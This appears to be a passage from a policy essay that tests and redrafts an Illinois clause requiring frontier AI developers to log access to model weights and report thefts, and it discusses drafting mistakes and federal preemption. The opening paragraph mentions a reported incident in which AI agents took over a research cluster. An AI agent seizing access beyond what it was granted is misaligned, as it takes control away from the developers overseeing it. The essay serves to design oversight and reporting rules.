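The new wording also gives sensible results for two real incidents. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' takeover of a research cluster in July 2026 if that access could have led to the weights of a frontier model, even without evidence of copying. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April appear to have reached only the service, so Anthropic would not have had to report a theft of weights.

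But the clause still fails in two cases. Illinois defines a frontier model as one whose developer has already used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. If a thief took an unfinished version after 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer could argue that it had not lost a frontier model. A developer that kept no logs might also never have reasonable grounds to believe anything. A second attempt deals with both:

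> A frontier developer shall log all access to the weights of its frontier models, including unfinished versions from any training run planned to exceed the threshold. It shall notify the Agency within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a person or AI system has taken, copied or passed on those weights without permission, or has gained access that would allow this, even if no harm has followed. This section does not apply to weights the developer has published.

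The words "passed on" cover an approved researcher who leaks a copy, as somebody apparently did with LLaMA. A skilled intruder could still avoid or alter the logs, so the annual audit should test the logs. No wording will get a report from a developer that is outside the state's reach or that trains a dangerous model below the threshold.

Developers would object that 24 hours is too short to establish the facts, and that they would have to report many false alarms. Illinois already lets them amend a report later, which answers most of the first objection. The second is fair, but the agency could reduce the burden by accepting initial reports of a few lines. Spies would also want the reports, which together would describe the weaknesses of every major laboratory. Illinois exempts them from its public records law, but the agency would have to protect them as carefully as developers protect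 their model weights.

A state emergency agency can do little about a foreign intelligence service. The Act allows the agency to pass reports to the federal government, but when weights are stolen, it would be better to require the agency to do so within hours.

### Common drafting mistakes

Legislators often exempt information that is already public, which is reasonable when a library book would be just as useful. Counting other AI models as public sources is a mistake, because each developer could then cite the last dangerous release to excuse its own. Illinois avoids this by exempting only what people can find from "a source other than a foundation model", and the New York State Senate's text has the same limit.

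Another mistake is to tie a duty to a condition with no clear end. Illinois requires large developers to keep each audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterward. Deployment of a hosted model ends when its developer closes the service, but deployment of an open-weight model might end when the download page closes, or might never end. A fixed number of years from first publication would be clearer.

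A law that overrides other laws can also remove the duties most likely to survive these events. Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. If the final version dealt only with release, it could remove Illinois's quarterly reports on internal use without replacing them. The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues. That would protect the stricter state duties, but companies might have to argue in court about which of two laws was stricter. Congress could avoid the argument by listing the state duties it meant to keep.
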